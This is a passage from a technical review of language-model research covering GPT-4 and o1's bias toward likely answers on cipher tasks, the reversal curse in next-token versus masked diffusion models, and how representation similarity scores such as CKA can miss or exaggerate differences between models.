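The steps were about equally accurate for likely and unlikely words, so nearly all of the difference arose when GPT-4 put the letters together. With a shift of 4, it spelled out 21 of the unlikely words correctly but then gave a wrong final answer for 14 of those. Prabhakar and colleagues illustrate this with a model that decodes S, T, A and Z in turn and then answers "STAY". For likely words, the same tendency to produce likely answers corrected far more errors than it caused.

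There may be another reason why GPT-4 gives so many right answers after wrong steps on rot-13. It has probably seen enough rot-13 to decode some words from memory, without relying on its steps.

When GPT-4 gave the wrong word, the right letters were already in its text, much as CLIP's image vectors contain the colours that its cosine similarity misses. Missing information therefore can't explain the failure in those cases. GPT-4 was also almost perfect on a version of the task that used number sequences instead of letters. One number sequence is usually about as likely as another, so the prior barely favours any answer. But in this version the model also didn't have to work out each letter's place in the alphabet, so the prior may not fully explain the better result.

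### o1 and later reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released as a preview in September 2024, was an early test of whether a different training objective reduces sensitivity to probability. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning to solve problems through a chain of thought, presumably in addition to ordinary next-token training. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the earlier tests on o1.

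On the shift cipher, o1 scored 92% for the most likely answers and 47% for the least likely, compared with GPT-4's 51% and 13%. The gap between likely and unlikely answers was therefore wider for o1, at 45 points, than for GPT-4, at 38. This is compatible with the Bayesian account, because o1 was nearly perfect on the likely answers but not yet on the unlikely ones. Accuracy also rose with the probability of the answer in the three other tasks tested.

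Task frequency mattered much less than before. In each of five pairs of tasks, o1 did about equally well on the common task and the rare one. For example, it correctly formed acronyms from second letters 99.9% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 3% of the time. Because scores near 100% can hide a difference, McCoy and colleagues also made two of the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with the letter i, o1 sorted them substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also decoded rot-13 better than a shift of 12 when the sentences were unlikely, but did equally well on both when they were likely.

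The number of tokens in o1's chain of thought provides a second measure of difficulty. OpenAI didn't show users the chain but reported its length. In all four tasks that varied the answer's probability, o1 tended to use more tokens for unlikely answers. It also used far more for the rare cipher and the rare kind of acronym than for the common ones, although its accuracy was almost the same. For the other three pairs of tasks, it used nearly the same number for both versions.

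These results suggest that training for reasoning reduced the effect of task frequency more than the effect of answer probability. They can't show that the new objective was responsible, since o1 may also have differed from GPT-4 in data and size. McCoy and colleagues propose two ways probability could still affect such a model. The model generates each line of reasoning as likely text, and it may also prefer a line of reasoning because the answer looks plausible.

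Later evidence is limited. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) tested several models on shift ciphers with 25 texts of English words and 25 of nonsense words. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model but wrote out its steps when decoding, did much better on the English texts.

| GPT-4o, decoding (% correct) | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 100 | 80 | 68 |
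| Nonsense words | 28 | 40 | 32 |

Musawi and Lu suggest that GPT-4o had memorised the coded forms of common words. Memorisation could explain much of the gap for a shift of 3, which Julius Caesar used and many web pages describe. It is a less convincing explanation for shifts of 6 and 9, which are rare on the web but still had gaps of 36 to 40 points. A bias towards likely text would produce a gap with every shift.

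Their results for single letters, which combine encoding and decoding, fit this too. With a shift of 3, GPT-4o got the first letter right almost as often for nonsense (94%) as for English (98%). For the third letter, the figures were 76% and 100%. The beginning of a word helps to predict the rest only if the word is English. But nonsense words tend to break into more tokens than common words, and unlike Prabhakar and colleagues, Musawi and Lu did not report controlling for this.

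Musawi and Lu also tried two reasoning models. QwQ-32B decoded none of the nonsense texts. Its reasoning often included doubts about its answer because the decoded text was not English, and it reached its output limit before giving a final answer. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included similar doubts about the one nonsense text it had to decode, but its answer was correct. It failed in all five attempts to encode the same text. In these cases, an unlikely answer led to doubts about sound reasoning. This is close to the second possibility McCoy and colleagues raised, but there were too few trials to show how common it is.

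Another sign comes from *CipherBank* (2025), a benchmark of encrypted text. In one breakdown of its rot-13 errors, wrongly decoded names were the largest group, at 38%. Names are harder to predict from context than most words, but the benchmark doesn't vary the answer's probability while holding other factors constant.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the original tests on the stronger reasoning models of late 2025 and 2026. Those models may do so well on short ciphers and word lists that accuracy would reveal little about their sensitivity to probability. A repeat would probably need much longer texts, or a comparison of thinking-token counts like the one for o1.

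### Is next-token prediction responsible?

The Bayesian derivation applies to any model that has learned which texts are common and is uncertain about how the input relates to the answer, whether or not it predicts words from left to right. A masked diffusion model also learns a distribution over texts, and *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) describes the order of prediction as the main difference between diffusion and autoregressive models. If both learned the same distribution, both would favour "own" over "owl" by the same factor of 50.

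No published study seems to have tested whether the probability of the answer affects the accuracy of masked or diffusion models in this way, so the evidence is only indirect. *Why mask diffusion does not work* (2025) reports that when a masked diffusion model predicts all its blanks at once, it often fills positions far from any visible word with commas and other very common tokens. This resembles GPT-4's production of famous sayings, in that the model relies on its prior where the input provides little evidence. *Empirical Analysis of Decoding Biases in Masked Diffusion Models* (2025) found that methods which fill in the most certain positions first favour frequent, trivial tokens such as line breaks and full stops. Suppressing these tokens improved accuracy on school mathematics. But this bias is in the order in which the model fills positions, and a common token can be correct.

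Another weakness on McCoy and colleagues' list does depend on order. An autoregressive model can't revise what it has already written. They asked GPT-4 for the price of a pen that costs $2 less than a pencil, when the two together cost $2.50. It correctly answered $0.25 when it explained its reasoning first, but said $1.25 when it had to answer first. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) found that autoregressive models became much less accurate when the prompt asked for the answer before the reasoning, while masked diffusion models kept their accuracy. A similar comparison using likely and unlikely answers would show whether sensitivity to probability also depends on predicting from left to right.

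The Ettin encoders and decoders would suit such a test because they were trained on the same text. They may be too small to decode rot-13, but they might be able to reverse a short list of words. If the encoders lost as much accuracy on unlikely sentences as the decoders did, next-token prediction couldn't be the specific cause.

A contrastive objective should behave differently because its ideal score, unlike an image captioner's, does not include how plausible a text is by itself. An ideal contrastive model that matched coded sentences to decoded ones would therefore not favor common sentences. If the evidence favored "owl" by 20 to 1, the model would pick "owl". A real contrastive model might still confuse the two sentences because they would rarely appear in the same batch.

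The objective therefore matters, but the relevant difference is probably between learning the probability of text and learning only how well two things match. The data determine which answers the prior favours. If 29 were as common as 30 in web text, a next-token model's prior would not favour 30 over 29.

The way an answer is read out from the model also contributes to its sensitivity to probability. Given a list of candidate answers, one can subtract each candidate's log-probability without the input from its log-probability with the input. In the example, this removes the factor of 50 and leaves odds of 20 to 1 for "owl", without changing the model. However, the prior also corrects mistakes, and Prabhakar and colleagues' counts suggest that without it GPT-4 would miss many common words that it now gets right.

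### Frequency effects in people

McCoy and colleagues cite research showing that people, too, process predictable sentences more easily than unlikely ones. They also cite an experiment in which Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi gave people sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter". Participants often understood this to mean that the daughter received the candle. McCoy and colleagues expect that people decoding the sentence about the owl would make some of the same substitutions as GPT-4.

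Language models also show other biases similar to people's. Ku and colleagues point out that people are more likely to judge an argument logically valid if they agree with its conclusion, and that language models share this bias. GPT-4's estimates of the probabilities of related events also break the rules of probability in much the same way as people's do.

None of these studies gave people the same ciphers and word lists as the models. McCoy and colleagues expect the effects to be weaker in people, who can follow a procedure regardless of whether the result makes sense. Someone who decodes "xcbrouw" with pencil and paper can check each letter and copy down the result. Their expectation is plausible, but in a fair comparison people would have to answer quickly and without notes, because GPT-4 answered most of the original questions immediately, without writing out any steps.

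If people showed the same pattern, it would be poor evidence of a flaw specific to next-token training. People don't learn mainly by predicting the next word of web pages, so a shared bias would suggest a more general cause, such as combining uncertain evidence with knowledge of what is common. The errors also wouldn't show that a model fails to understand the task, since a proofreader can miss "owl" in place of "own" and still know what both words mean.

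A difference in the size of the effect between people and models would be more informative. The Bayesian account predicts that people would substitute likely words more often under time pressure, when they have less evidence from each letter, and rarely when they can check their work. In Prabhakar and colleagues' study, GPT-4 had the right letters in its context and still wrote the wrong word in 14 of 21 cases. If people almost never did this with the right letters written down, the models' problem would be less having a prior than continuing to rely on it after working out the answer.

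## Facts learned in one direction only

Predicting text from left to right also affects which facts a model can recall. After training on "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", a language model can often answer "Who is Uriah Hawthorne?" but not "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) documented and named this failure. The training objective explains the failure in next-token models, but it doesn't fully explain why some masked models avoid it.

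### The experiment with invented names

Berglund and colleagues needed facts that no model had seen, so they had GPT-4 invent people and descriptions. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each in 30 different wordings. Another 30 facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to help the model learn that such facts are reversible. They then asked the model new questions about the first two groups.

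| Order in training (GPT-3, % correct) | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50% is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. Exact matching could also hide partial knowledge, so the researchers compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training data. They found no significant difference in any of 12 runs across four model sizes, and in 11 of the runs the right name was slightly less likely than the random one.

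GPT-3 can reverse a statement in its prompt. Given the statement and three worked examples, even the smallest model gave the reversed answer at least 97% of the time. The models can therefore infer "B is A" from "A is B", and the failure concerns facts stored in their weights during training.

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity only 33% of the time when given the parent. This is weaker evidence, because the second test used only parents that GPT-4 had already named, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each name comes first in its training text. A preference for likely answers would not explain the result, since the celebrity's name is usually more common than the parent's.

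People also find it harder to recall a sequence backwards, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as this one.

### What next-token training leaves unchanged

A very simple model shows how the failure arises. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, consider a text of just two tokens, $A$ and then $B$. Let $Y_{C,A}$ be the score the model gives to token $C$ after token $A$, so that $p(C\mid A)$ is proportional to $e^{Y_{C,A}}$. The loss for the second token is $L=-\log p(B\mid A)$, and its derivatives are

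$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial Y_{B,A}}=-(1-p(B\mid A)),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial Y_{C,A}}=p(C\mid A)\ \text{ for } C\neq B,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial Y_{C,B}}=0\ \text{ for all } C$$

Each training step raises the score of $B$ after $A$, lowers the scores of the other tokens after $A$, and leaves the scores after $B$ unchanged. If all the scores start at zero, $p(B\mid A)$ approaches 1, while $p(A\mid B)$ stays at chance, which is 0.01% with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens.

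This version simplifies a result for a one-layer transformer from *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024). In a full network, many predictions share the same weights, so learning that $B$ follows $A$ could in principle affect what follows $B$. Berglund and colleagues suggest it would make sense for training on "A is B" to also store information about A in the model's representation of B. But the gradient depends only on the current prediction, and predicting B from A doesn't require that information.

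Unlike the confusions of contrastive and masked models, this failure can remain even when the training loss is at its minimum. If no training text contains "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is", the loss does not depend on how the model would complete that phrase. This fits the finding that larger models did no better.

The weights may still contain enough information to answer the question. By Bayes' rule,

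$$p(A\mid B)\propto p(B\mid A)\,p(A)$$

and next-token training teaches the model both factors on the right. Given a list of names, one could have the model score "is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" after each of them, weight each score by the probability of the name, and pick the highest. For well-learned facts this should find Uriah Hawthorne without any retraining. It would be slow and would require a list of candidates, but it suggests that part of the failure lies in the readout.

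### Changing which tokens the model predicts

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, treat the reversal curse as part of a more general problem. The probability of a two-token text can be factorized in two ways:

$$p(x_1)\,p(x_2\mid x_1)=p(x_2)\,p(x_1\mid x_2)$$

Next-token training teaches a model to predict each token only from the tokens before it. A model has the factorization curse if it gives the same text different probabilities depending on the order in which it predicts the tokens.

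One experiment tested whether the objective is responsible by training models on pairs of two-token keys and values, along with some questions about them. The test questions asked for the value of a key or the key of a value. One of the objectives was to predict masked tokens at all masking rates, which is essentially how masked diffusion models train.

| Training (% correct) | Value from key | Key from value |
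|---|---|---|
| Next token | 100 | 0 |
| Next token, with each text also reversed token by token | 100 | 0 |
| Masking at a fixed rate | 21 | 22 |
| Masking at all rates | 100 | 100 |

These models had different architectures, but Kitouni and colleagues report consistent results when they used one architecture for all the objectives, so the difference in this task comes from the objective.

Fixed-rate masking worked poorly in both directions. To learn to produce a whole name, a model needs examples in which the whole name is hidden. At a masking rate of 15%, a five-token name is completely hidden in only about one text in 13,000. With rates drawn evenly from 0 to 1, this happens in one text in six, although the rest of the text is then often hidden too.

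The model trained with masking at all rates also scored 100% in both directions on a task with chains of three items, where it had to tell what came before an item from what came after it. This shows that it hadn't simply learned to treat every relation as symmetric.

The advantage of masking at all rates was much smaller on real text. Kitouni and colleagues trained models with 100 million parameters on Wikipedia passages and tested them on the facts in those passages. The next-token model answered 14% of questions correctly in the order of the text and 4.3% in reverse. The model trained with masking at all rates answered 11% and 7.9% correctly. Mistral 7B, a larger next-token model, scored 21% and 5.2% after fine-tuning on the passages, but its reverse score had been about the same before fine-tuning.

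### Training on reversed text

Another approach keeps the next-token loss and adds reversed copies of the training texts. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, found that this can work very well, depending on which words stay together during the reversal. In one task, they trained a model on pairs of invented names, showing it every pair in one order and half of the pairs in the reverse order. They then tested it on the reversed pairs it had not seen.

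| Training text (% correct) | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With all words reversed | 95.8 | 16.9 | 2.0 |
| With the order reversed but names intact | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| With random segments of up to three words reversed | 100 | 100 | 79.2 |

Reversing every word turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", so the model learns to write the name backwards. In an experiment with biographies of 100,000 invented people, a model trained this way got 99% of last names right but no full names when given all the other details. When the reversal kept names intact, the model got 99% of full names right but only 0.3% of last names when it had to give them alone, because it could produce the last name only after writing the first.

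None of these methods could identify a person from a birth date alone. In a reversed biography, the name comes last, so the model learns to predict it from all the other details together. Masking at all rates also trains the model to predict the name from random subsets of those details. In a similar test with 10,000 people, Kitouni and colleagues' model identified 68% from their birth dates.

Golovneva and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on invented celebrities. After normal fine-tuning, the model named the right person from a description 0% of the time. Adding reversed text with names intact raised this to 90%, and adding reversed random segments raised it to 99%. The benefit was smaller in a pretraining test, which trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on half as much text but in both directions. Given a celebrity's parent and ten attempts, this model named the celebrity 10.4% of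 the time, compared with 3.9% for a model trained normally with the same amount of computation.

A next-token model can learn a fact in both directions if the training text presents it both ways. But training on reversed text changes the objective as well as the data, because predicting the next word of the reversed text amounts to predicting the previous word of the original. Hard negatives have a similar effect in contrastive training.

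*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that changing only the mix of fine-tuning data, without using reversed text, let a one-billion-parameter next-token model answer 50% of the reversed questions correctly. The paper attributes the remaining errors to a shortcut that the model can learn instead.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suspect that the curse arises because transformers may represent the same concept inconsistently and mix different concepts together. They avoided it without special data or access to later tokens, using a design that predicts representations instead of tokens. Because this design also changes the training objective, the result doesn't show that the architecture alone causes the curse.

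### Why masked diffusion models can reverse facts

Jeon and colleagues point out a gap in the usual explanation of why masked diffusion models do better on reversed questions, which is that they learn to predict tokens from the text on both sides. Hiding A in "A is B" gives "BLANK is B", which teaches the model to predict A from a B on its right, but the reversed question, "B is BLANK", puts B on the left. If that order never occurs in training, the masked loss doesn't determine the answer any more than the next-token loss does.

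They explain the transfer with a one-layer model. The score that token $B$ at position $j$ contributes to the answer $A$ at a blank in position $i$ is

$$\alpha_{ij}\,Y_{A,B}$$

where $Y_{A,B}$ measures how strongly $B$ supports $A$, regardless of position, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of the blank's attention that goes to $B$. Training on "BLANK is B" raises $Y_{A,B}$. The question "B is BLANK" uses the same $Y_{A,B}$, so the model can answer it as long as the blank still pays enough attention to $B$.

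The objective provides the training signal by hiding A while B is visible. This raises $Y_{A,B}$, which next-token training on "A is B" does not change.

The architecture has to make that signal usable in both orders. The blank must be able to attend to tokens on its right, and position should affect only how much attention a token gets, not what the token contributes. RoPE, the position encoding in most current language models, works this way. BERT instead adds a position vector to each token, so the same word contributes something different in each place.

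Jeon and colleagues tested this by changing only the position encoding of a one-layer masked diffusion model. The training sequences contained a lower-case letter, its capital somewhere to the right, and filler. At test time, the model had to predict the lower-case letter when the capital was on the left.

| Position encoding (sequences of ten tokens, % correct) | Trained order | Reversed order |
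|---|---|---|
| Learned position vectors | 98.3 | 11.5 |
| RoPE | 99.3 | 43.1 |
| ALiBi | 99.7 | 99.8 |

ALiBi adjusts attention only by distance. Among models trained with the same masking objective on the same data, accuracy on the reversed order ranged from 11.5% to 99.8% depending on the architecture. A one-layer next-token model scored 99.8% on the trained order and 0% on the reversed order.

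However, order carries no meaning in this task, so a model loses nothing by largely ignoring it. In ordinary language, "Alice likes Bob" doesn't imply "Bob likes Alice", and Jeon and colleagues warn against treating the table as a general ranking of position encodings. Their proofs cover only one layer, and the RoPE proof relies on a statistical assumption they have not established for real models. When they fine-tuned the masked diffusion model LLaDA on facts in one order, the probability of the right answer also rose for the reverse order, as the theory predicts.

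A model can answer both questions while storing the fact separately for each direction. In the one-layer model, $Y_{A,B}$ and $Y_{B,A}$ are separate numbers, and masking trains both. In experiments with masked objectives, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026, *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*) found that models learned to reverse a fact only if training required them to predict the entity the original statement starts with. The models seemed to store the two directions as distinct entries.

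### Accuracy in large diffusion models

Jeon and colleagues also fine-tuned large models on facts in one direction and tested them in both. Each cell below gives accuracy in the trained direction, then in reverse. The last row uses T-REx, a broader set of facts.

| Facts in training (% correct) | LLaDA 8B | Dream 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From parent to child | 76.7 / 48.3 | 62.0 / 50.0 | 89.9 / 0.5 | 99.0 / 3.0 |
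| From child to parent | 87.7 / 43.7 | 83.0 / 54.0 | 89.0 / 1.4 | 100.0 / 1.0 |
| T-REx | 92.3 / 81.5 | 83.0 / 35.0 | 89.8 / 2.3 | 100.0 / 0.0 |

LLaDA and Dream, the two diffusion models, do far better in reverse than the next-token models but still lose accuracy, and Dream loses more than half of it on T-REx. Dream started from a next-token model, which may have contributed to this. Jeon and colleagues interpret Qwen3.5's scores as suggesting that reasoning models don't automatically avoid the reversal curse. But they limited answers to 32 tokens, too few for the model to reason at any length.

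A test without fine-tuning shows a smaller advantage. *Large Language Diffusion Models* asked models for the next or previous line of 496 famous Chinese poems. LLaDA got 48.8% of next lines and 42.4% of previous lines right. Qwen2.5 7B got 75.9% and 38.0%, and GPT-4o got 82.7% and 34.3%. LLaDA's results are more balanced mainly because it is much worse at next lines. Its lead over Qwen2.5 on previous lines is small enough to be due to chance.

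*DiffER* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that after LLaDA learned to name the CEO of a company, it answered 84% of such questions correctly. When asked which company a CEO ran, it was right less than 1% of the time.

The training procedure probably explains much of this. LLaDA first made three passes over statements such as "A's CEO is B" with random masking. It then made 50 passes over questions and answers with only the answers masked, so this stage trained only one direction, as next-token prediction does. When He and colleagues reversed the questions in this second stage, LLaDA could name a company's CEO only 0.24% of the time, although the first-stage statements had included that fact. The second stage evidently determined most of what the model could recall.

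The wording of the questions also affects accuracy. After training on "A's parent is whom?", LLaDA answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92% of the time and "Who is B's child?" 47% of the time. But it got 24% right on "Whose child is A?", which has the same answer as "Who is A's parent?" Some of the errors on reversed questions may therefore come from unfamiliar wording.

He et al. proposed a remedy that hides whole names at once and adds reversed versions of 200 facts, along with exercises on inverse relations. After training on the original questions, LLaDA's accuracy on reversed questions was only one to three percentage points higher with the remedy, and its accuracy on companies and their CEOs stayed below 3%.

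## When similarity scores register a failure and when they miss it

A similarity score connects the claim that models' representations converge to the failures in their answers only if it drops noticeably when one model loses a distinction that another keeps. CKA compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs in two models, and neighbour overlap compares each input's nearest neighbours. Both scores can stay near their maximum even when one model has a complete blind spot.

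### A toy model without binding

Suppose every scene has ten independent yes-or-no features and one binding feature, which records which of two objects has which colour. Model X stores each of the ten features as +1 or −1 and the binding feature as +0.5 or −0.5. Model Y stores only the ten. The 2,048 possible scenes form 1,024 pairs whose members differ only in binding. X gives the two scenes in a pair different vectors, so a probe can always tell them apart, but Y gives them the same vector, so no readout can do better than chance.

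Over all 2,048 scenes, the features average to zero and are uncorrelated, and the formula for linear CKA reduces to

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{10}{\sqrt{10+0.5^4}\,\sqrt{10}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.0625/10}}\approx 0.997$$

The binding feature makes up 2.4% of the variation in X's vectors, but it enters the CKA formula as the fourth power of its size, so it barely affects the score. In CLIP's image embeddings of the coloured animals, treating objects as units accounted for 13 percentage points of the variation. If the binding feature had a 13% share in X, CKA would still be 0.90, or 0.99 if that share were spread evenly over ten directions.

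Neighbour overlap depends on the distances from each scene to the others.

| Compared with a given scene | Number of scenes | Squared distance in X | Squared distance in Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same features, other binding | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One feature different, same binding | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| One feature different, other binding | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Two or more features different | 2,026 | 8 or more | 8 or more |

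Every scene has the same 21 nearest neighbours in both models, so the overlap is 1 with $k=21$. With $k=10$, the overlap depends on how one breaks ties, because 20 scenes in Y are tied for nine places. Breaking ties at random gives an average overlap of about 0.51. But comparing Y with a copy of itself, with ties broken independently in each, also gives 0.51, so the lower score doesn't show that only one of the models has binding.

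The choice of test inputs matters as much as the choice of score. If the binding value is the same in every test scene, centring removes it and CKA is exactly 1. Ordinary photographs come close to this for some relations, such as eating, because they show horses eating grass but never the reverse. Leaving out one member of each swapped pair isn't enough to produce this result if the binding value still varies among the remaining scenes.

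Y has the same vector for both members of a swapped pair, so centring a single pair reduces Y's vectors to zero and makes CKA undefined (0/0). The full set consists entirely of swapped pairs, but its CKA is still 0.997 because the differences between pairs are much larger than the differences within them. Subtracting each pair's average from its two vectors would reveal the failure, since X would keep its ±0.5 and Y would have only zeros.

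### Rotations and stretches

Both scores ignore rotations of either model's vectors. That makes sense for comparing separate models, but CLIP's cosine similarity works only if matching image and caption vectors point the same way. If two-dimensional image and caption vectors match perfectly and all the caption vectors are then rotated by 90 degrees, the cosine similarity of every true pair drops from 1 to 0, while the CKA between the two encoders stays at 1. CLIP's trouble with swapped colours is partly a misalignment of this general kind, since applying a learned matrix to the caption vectors fixed most of it in simple scenes.

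*Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly?* (2024) compared CLIP's image encoder with its text encoder, and DINOv2 with a RoBERTa text encoder that was not trained to match it. CKA, a similarity score, behaved similarly for both pairs. The paper suggests that most of CLIP's performance comes from its projection heads, the final layers that map images and captions into a shared space. If so, CKA between the encoders largely misses how contrastive training helps CLIP match images with captions.

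CKA can also fall when nothing is lost. Multiplying one of Y's ten features by 10 lowers its CKA with the original Y to 0.34, yet a linear probe can recover exactly the same information from both versions. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that training can produce such differences by itself. They studied linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress an input into a representation and reconstruct it with a final linear layer. If $h$ is the representation and $W$ the final layer, then for any invertible matrix $V$

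$$Wh=(WV^{-1})(Vh)$$

so two networks can compute the same outputs from differently stretched representations. With ordinary gradient descent and unlimited data, none of 500 pairs of networks reached a CKA of 0.99. Adding weight decay, which penalises large weights, made the representations agree reliably once there were enough data.

Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two models give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the difference comes from the final layer. A blind spot therefore always shows up as a difference in the representation or the readout. But that difference may lower CKA by only 0.003, as in the toy example, and a much larger drop can be harmless.

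### Testing the scores against behaviour

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested whether similarity scores track differences in what real networks can do. In one test, they took the vectors from BERT's last layer and deleted their principal components, the independent directions of variation, starting with the smallest. As they deleted more components, a probe for whether a sentence is positive or negative became less accurate. They counted the damage as detectable once the altered vectors differed from the originals by more than the vectors of two BERT models trained from different random seeds differ from each other.

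| Measure | Components deleted before the change is detectable (%) | Probe accuracy by then, down from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97 | 63 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | about 85 | 70 |
| PWCCA | about 55 | 75 |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing before CKA changed detectably. This is probably because, as in the toy example, CKA gives very little weight to directions along which the representations vary only slightly.

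The Procrustes distance measures how closely one set of vectors can be rotated onto the other. PWCCA, which finds correlated directions in the two sets, detected the damage earliest but was also highly sensitive to harmless differences. By this measure, the seventh layers of two BERT models with different random seeds were less similar than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

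Ding and colleagues then built larger benchmarks from sets of related networks. In each set, they took the most accurate network as the reference and checked whether networks farther from it under each measure also differed more in accuracy. The Procrustes distance did consistently well, while CKA and the correlation-based measures did worse when the networks differed in layer depth or deleted components.

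They also looked at accuracy on unusual inputs, which can vary a lot between networks that differ only in their random seed. The similarity measures, computed on ordinary inputs, sometimes predicted these differences, but on one set of networks none did significantly better than chance. This resembles the problem of blind spots, where models do equally well on familiar tests but differ on special ones. But the networks within each set shared a training objective, so the results show how reliable the scores are, not how the objective affects blind spots.

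Model stitching also compares two networks, by connecting the first part of one to the last part of the other through a small trained layer. If the combination works well, the networks count as functionally similar. In the toy example, stitching the representation of X to the rest of Y would work perfectly, because the connecting layer could drop the binding feature. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) discusses a real version of this problem, in which networks that rely on different visual cues still appear compatible.

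Their solution is to test whether the second network distinguishes images that the first represents almost identically. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the first network represents it almost exactly like the original. They then train the connecting layer to reproduce the second network's responses to these artificial images. If the second network responds differently to the original and its artificial counterpart, the layer learns the wrong responses, and the combined network does worse on real images. With this method, they found that small image classifiers trained to resist adversarial images had less in common with ordinary ones than standard stitching had suggested.

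### Language models on hard and easy problems

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models' similarity with their success on 800 problems covering mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. Their main sample was 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They recorded each model's vectors at the last token of the problem and averaged CKA over all 91 pairs.

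| Comparison | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Hard problems (at most 4 of 14 models correct) | 0.897 |
| Easy problems (at least 10 of 14 correct) | 0.830 |
| Both models correct | 0.897 |
| One model correct, one wrong | 0.935 |
| Both models wrong | 0.959 |
| Layers before the decision | 0.875 |
| Layers after the decision | 0.274 |

The models' representations were more alike on problems that most of the models failed. They were also more alike when one model was right and the other wrong than when both were right, so high CKA on a problem didn't mean that two models would give the same answer. Adding two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters gave a similar gap in CKA between hard and easy problems.

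The pattern doesn't hold in every subject. It reversed in mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones, and the gap for everyday situations was only 0.007. The gaps in the four subjects average about 0.02, but the gap is 0.067 when all the problems are pooled, so part of the pooled gap may come from hard and easy problems having different mixes of subjects.

Usama and Chang define the decision as the layer where a probe can first predict better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. The steep fall in CKA after that point suggests models encode problems in similar ways but process them differently. But they also report an average CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 after the decision.

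They also tested whether models share information about their own correctness. A probe trained on one model predicted another model's correctness 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the relevant part of the representation changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers, depending on the test. They conclude that the models share this information but hardly use it. But the probe had found very little information, so one wouldn't expect its removal to change many answers.

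In a control that may be the most important result for the convergence claim, models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. Much of the similarity therefore comes from the shared architecture, and Usama and Chang argue that training makes models less similar.

The embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, had a CKA of exactly 0.000. The paper attributes this to the models' different vocabularies, but unrelated vectors usually give a value slightly above zero. If every prompt ended with the same token, the vectors at that layer would be identical for all problems, and CKA would have no variation to compare, as with the single swapped pair in the toy example.

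All of these models predict the next token, so the study can't show whether a different objective would make them less alike. It shows only that similarity and success don't always go together among models with the same objective.

### The dispute over convergence

Researchers also disagree about whether representations converge as models improve. Much of the dispute is about how similar unrelated representations look by chance. For neighbour overlap, the chance level doesn't depend on the model. For CKA, Shi and colleagues give it as

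$$\frac{\sqrt{d_A\,d_B}}{n-1}$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the models' effective dimensions, which are high when the variation is spread over many directions. If both are 100, chance CKA on 1,024 inputs is about 0.10, ten times the chance level for neighbour overlap with $k=10$. Larger models often have more effective dimensions, so their CKA can rise without any real convergence. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers often report the highest score over all pairs of layers, which gives larger models more chances of a high score.

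Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects. They repeatedly shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, compute the highest score over layers each time, and find the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of these chance scores exceed. The calibrated version of a score $s$ is then

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

They applied this to the 1,024 Wikipedia images that Huh and colleagues had used. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are close to each other but not on the distances between them, which they call the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. It is a weaker version of the platonic hypothesis, because models that agreed on all distances would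 also agree on neighbours.

Shi and colleagues reply that the calibration can remove a real trend. The chance level of CKA differs from layer to layer, so the threshold may come from one layer and the highest real score from another. Suppose a small model's best score is 0.30 and its threshold is 0.10. A larger model's best score is 0.35, but its threshold of 0.25 comes from a different layer, one with many effective dimensions. The calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.13, so the larger model looks less similar even though its best layer scored higher. Neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its chance level is the same for every layer.

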